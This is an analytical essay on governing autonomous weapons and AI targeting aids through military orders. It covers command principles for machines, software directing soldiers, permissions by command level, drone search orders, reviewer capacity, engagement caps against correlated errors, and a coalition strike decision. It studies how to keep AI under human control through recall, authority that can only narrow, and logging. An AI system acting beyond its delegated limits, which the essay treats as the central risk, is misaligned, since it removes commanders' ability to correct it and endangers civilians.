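Hepworth and colleagues ask which of six common principles of mission command apply to machines. In a similar assessment for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because a commander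 can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander.

The more generous verdict rests partly on recent progress in AI and partly on the ambulance story, in which the authors decided how the vehicle would behave. The story illustrates what such an order might look like, but it is not evidence that real software would interpret "prioritise concealment over speed" correctly. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured shared understanding between a commander and a machine.

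A human subordinate can question an order. A driver, for example, might object to the covered route because a patrol saw mines there yesterday. The vehicle in the story repeats its orders back and sets out options, and a language model may well object without being asked. But the commander has little reason to count on a machine to object when it matters. Officers learn over months which lieutenants speak up, but a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight, so what a commander has learned about it may no longer hold.

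A human subordinate also understands what the order is for. If the patient died halfway, a driver would see there was no need to hurry any more. The vehicle monitors the patient's vital signs, so a programmer could write a rule for this, but would have to think of it first. People also tend to see more understanding in a machine than it has. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might take this for affection, but a quirk of its programming makes it favour a familiar beacon.

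The threat of a court martial gives a lieutenant a reason to be careful, but punishing a machine would achieve nothing. In reply, Hepworth and colleagues point out that humans always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment, and that existing military rules can hold the unit accountable. But when many people are involved in those decisions, each can blame another. The order can at least name one officer who answers for the permission given to the machine.

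These differences suggest that software should have less freedom than a subordinate to depart from its orders. Good officers use the commander's intent to do less than their orders allow when circumstances change, and sometimes to do more, but software that controls a weapon should only be able to do less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar restriction in a legal and technical scheme for governing AI agents. A learning component would study an officer's past decisions and could then refuse new requests or refer them to the officer, but could not approve them.

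This rule will sometimes make a machine stop when a good soldier would have carried on, and a target will escape. That seems acceptable in an attack, but it may not be when defending a ship against missiles, so the captain has to make the original limits wide enough for the threat.

### When software directs people

The advice in this section assumes that people command machines. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recommended "centaur" teams, which combine the speed of software with human flexibility. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to be "minotaurs" instead, in which an AI directs several soldiers.

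Sparrow and Henschke reason that software has become good at planning and ranking faster than robots have become good at moving through mud, clearing buildings or carrying ammunition. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers through handheld devices what to fetch and from where. The goods have no fixed places, so the workers could not find them without it. Sparrow and Henschke also see an ethical reason to have software direct soldiers in a similar way. As fighting speeds up, it could coordinate soldiers faster than an officer could, prevent friendly fire and keep more of them alive.

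If software would save those lives, a commander would need a good reason not to use it. But the benefit is a prediction, and a battlefield is much less orderly than a warehouse. A warehouse worker can also ignore a foolish instruction and at worst lose the job, while a soldier has a duty to obey lawful orders. Soldiers may not welcome the arrangement either. Hepworth and colleagues cite a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in human-directed teams than in machine-directed ones.

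The White House memorandum of June 2026 leaves software out of the chain of command, so an American soldier's duty to obey its instructions would depend on an officer having adopted them in advance. An order that lets software give people instructions should therefore name the officer whose authority those instructions carry and tell soldiers whom to call if an instruction looks wrong.

### Permissions by level of command

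Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, would give software different permissions at different levels of the Brazilian armed forces:

| Use | What the software may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Gather non-sensitive data and write reports | Any action that affects operational systems |
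| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios | All decisions, by general officers and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Combine information from the whole theatre and propose courses of action | Approval by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Read live sensor data and issue alerts and suggestions | Direct control of anything that affects a weapon |

Braga and colleagues' scheme usefully separates the data software can read from the actions it can take. At the tactical level, the software may read a ship's live radar picture but may not control the ship's guns. Braga and colleagues would also log every instruction and, in trials, measure how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its suggestions.

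But the scheme only lets software recommend, so it gives no guidance to a ship's captain who has no time to approve each shot. The level of command is also an imperfect guide to danger. A program that suggests a new course for a ship would have the same tactical permissions as one that ranks its targets, though a mistake in ranking targets is much more likely to kill a civilian.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, proposes adjusting a system's autonomy to the mission, with closer human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy for software when time is short. But a decision can be both risky and urgent, such as whether to strike a militant who is about to drive out of a crowded market. The essay proposes human checkpoints at set thresholds but doesn't specify the thresholds. An order therefore has to establish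 in advance whether risk or urgency takes priority. For attacks, the sensible rule is that the force does not attack if there is no time for the required check.

### What the order has to fix

Blycha and colleagues show how an order could contain limits that software can test. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with precise rules, each of which states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and who must be notified. An officer approves the plan, and the system records that officer's name. In their fictional exercise, a search and rescue drone flies through mountains where it will probably lose its link. Hardware inside the drone checks each manoeuvre against the rules, whether or not the link is working. The drone's authority lapses at the limits in the plan, and losing the link never gives it more freedom.

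They also warn that such rules do not restrict anything their author forgot to include. A drone that may attack "rocket launchers inside this box" could obey that rule and still attack a launcher parked beside a full school. The order therefore has to be fairly complete.

Suppose a joint task force wants one of its battalions to send drones to search a valley overnight for rocket launchers. The drones will choose the individual launchers. The order needs at least nine parts, and the battalion's commander is not the best person to set some of them.

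| What the order fixes | Better placed to set it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Operational commander | Has the lawyers, the approved target sets and the test results for the software |
| Area | Tactical commander, inside an outer boundary | Knows where the battalion's patrols and the local people are |
| Time | Tactical commander, up to a maximum | Knows how quickly information about the valley goes out of date |
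| Permitted civilian harm | Operational commander | Is further from the fighting and can apply one standard to every unit |
| Number of engagements | Operational commander | Can count across all units that use the same software |
| Conditions for referral upward | Operational commander | Has to provide the people who will answer |
| Behaviour when communications fail | Tactical commander, from tested options | Knows where the drones may lose their link and what lies under the route home |
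| Who can recall the drones | Operational commander | Can reach every unit and see a fault that affects several of them |
| What the system records | Operational commander | Needs comparable records, and a unit should not choose the evidence about itself |

The battalion commander should be able to tighten any of these limits but not loosen them. Blycha and colleagues apply the same principle to every step of delegation, so that nobody can pass on more authority than they received.

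Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes, would be a sensible default, and rocket launchers would qualify. A limit on civilian harm is harder to write, because one such as "no more than five civilians" requires the software to estimate who is nearby, which trained people often got wrong in Mosul and Gaza. The task force could instead permit no expected civilian harm and require the drones to refer any launcher near a building to a person. A drone with no communications link should leave such a launcher alone.

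Some referrals may need more than one approval. Blycha and colleagues would let a force designate kinds of attack that can proceed only if, say, a commander and a legal officer approve separately. Each approval would cover only the act under review, so the software could not treat it as permission for a similar one.

When communications fail, the battalion commander might choose to have the drones return, land, or finish an attack that a person has already approved. In some places, letting them keep searching until their time runs out may also be reasonable. The drones should never get a larger area or a new class of target.

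A recall command may not stop the machine. Defense One (2015) pointed out that Patriot crews could physically reach a malfunctioning battery and disable it. Nobody can do that to a drone in flight, and a software stop works only if the link holds and the drone still responds to commands. Limits on time and engagements are especially important because they end the permission without anyone having to send a message.

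Anyone in the chain of command who sees a mistake should be able to stop the drones, but only the officer who granted the permission should be able to restart them. The order should also specify whether software may pass part of its task to other machines, which Hepworth and colleagues would allow. If so, a recall must reach those machines too. In Blycha and colleagues' scheme, withdrawing one system's authority also cancels the authority of every machine below it, though a machine without a link won't receive the cancellation until it reconnects.

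The records should show which version of the order was in force, what data the software used, what it rejected or referred to a person, and who approved each attack. Inspectors need records of the rejections as much as of the attacks, because a drone that never rejects anything may have limits that are too loose.

### How many nominations people can review

The conditions for referral determine how much work the reviewers get. Suppose that software sends a headquarters 120 nominations an hour and that checking one properly takes three minutes. That makes 360 minutes of work every hour, so the headquarters needs six reviewers working without breaks. Two reviewers would have only one minute for each nomination.

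Two reviewers who spent three minutes on each nomination would check 40 an hour and leave 80 unchecked. The order has to specify what happens to those 80. If they expire, the force loses some targets, but if they go ahead unchecked, a staff shortage at the headquarters has given the software engagement authority.

Blycha and colleagues would have the order limit the rate of referrals. If too many arrive, the system would either narrow what the software may do or require a second approver. Narrowing is better, since requiring a second approver worsens the shortage of reviewers. If a quarter of the 120 nominations needed a second three-minute check, the headquarters would need the equivalent of seven and a half reviewers.

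The order can require each approval to be recorded against a named person. The record can later show who approved everything without looking, but it cannot make anyone think carefully. The operational commander can help by limiting nominations to what the staff can review. A headquarters with two reviewers should set its software to send no more than 40 nominations an hour.

### What a standing permission can cost

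A standing permission lets a weapon attack any target within the order's limits without separate approval for each attack. Suppose a group of drones makes 30 engagements an hour, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and it takes half an hour to notice a problem and recall the drones. They will make 15 engagements before the recall, with 0.75 expected errors. If the order requires an officer to renew the permission after every four engagements, the expected number of errors before a renewal is 0.2, and the maximum is four.

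| | No cap | Cap of four |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements before recall or renewal | 15 | 4 |
| Expected errors | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Errors in the worst case | 15 | 4 |

The cap helps only if the officer looks at what the drones have hit before renewing. At 30 engagements an hour, the drones reach the cap of four in eight minutes. An officer who renews automatically will have allowed about 15 engagements after half an hour, the same as with no cap. Stopping the drones for a three-minute check each time lowers the rate to about 22 an hour. If the drones send back no pictures, as in the reported test near Bakhmut, the officer has nothing to check until somebody inspects the area.

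The averages also don't show how likely the worst case is. If the errors were independent, the chance that all four engagements were wrong would be 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000, which a commander could reasonably ignore.

But copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software works perfectly on 19 nights out of 20, and on the twentieth, snow makes it mistake every civilian lorry for a launcher. Its average error rate is still 5 per cent, and the expected number of errors under the cap is still 0.2. The chance that all four engagements are wrong is now one in 20, 8,000 times higher than if the errors were independent. Without a cap, there is the same one in 20 chance of 15 wrong attacks. A test report that gave only average accuracy would not distinguish this software from software that makes independent errors.

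Scharre warned in 2016 that a failing weapon could, in an extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The damage it can do depends on the danger of its task and surroundings, and on how long it takes someone to correct it. If every weapon of that type had the same fault, many could fail at once. Human crews can also share mistakes, particularly if they had the same training, but they are not exact copies of one another. If a person must approve each engagement, that person has a chance to notice the first mistake before the weapon repeats it.

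The cap therefore has to cover all the drones together. Ten drones with a cap of four each could make 40 wrong attacks in the same snowfall. If the drones can't communicate well enough to keep a common count, the battalion has to divide the total before launch, for example by giving four drones one engagement each. After one confirmed error, the operational commander should suspend all drones running the same software, in every unit, until somebody knows the cause.

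### Ninety seconds at 0247

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes a good test of these ideas. At 0247 an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters receives a recommendation to strike one of seven targets on a dynamic list. A partner country supplied the AI model. That country's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying activity around the target, but the commander has never met them. The software gives a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

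No procedure covers this, so the commander invents one. The commander asks the legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, asks the partner's intelligence staff a question, and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

The software in this case only recommends, so an order would govern what it may nominate and what checks must follow. Many of the commander's questions could have been answered long before 0247. The operational commander could have decided whose rules of engagement applied when the Australians joined the headquarters, along with the class of target, the permitted civilian harm and the conditions for using a partner's model. The list had existed since the previous shift, so someone had time to examine the evidence behind each target.

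The article offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff attach a warning to recommendations that rest on suspect data or a recently updated model.
- A second authority must agree to certain strikes, such as those above a harm threshold or those a partner's system recommends.
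- The legal officer asks five set questions.
- The unit keeps a record of each strike for review.

The five questions are sensible, but thirty seconds allows only six seconds for each question and its answer. The questions about the source of the data and Australian rules of engagement belong in the earlier review. Moving them there would leave ten seconds for each of the other three, which are whether evidence independent of the AI supports the target, whether the estimate of civilian harm still holds, and what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds.

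The question about independent evidence matters most, because a second officer who looks at the same model's output may only repeat its mistake. The score of 0.94 is also less reassuring than it looks. If 6 per cent of recommendations with that score were wrong, and all seven targets had the same score and independent errors, the chance of at least one being wrong would be about 35 per cent. The score may also measure only how well the target matches a description, not who else is in the building.

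With the earlier questions settled, the commander could spend the ninety seconds checking what might have changed: whether this is still the same target, and whether anyone has arrived. That is much more manageable, though a tired officer could still go through every step and accept what the screen shows. The article treats the software's influence on the commander's judgement as a separate problem from writing the procedure, and no order can fully solve it.

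The second authority might also be impossible to reach in time. The article lets each unit set the maximum delay, but the order should also state that the strike lapses unless both people approve it before the window closes. The target may then escape, but the operational commander would have accepted that risk when writing the order, and the officer on duty at 0247 would not have to justify letting the time run out.
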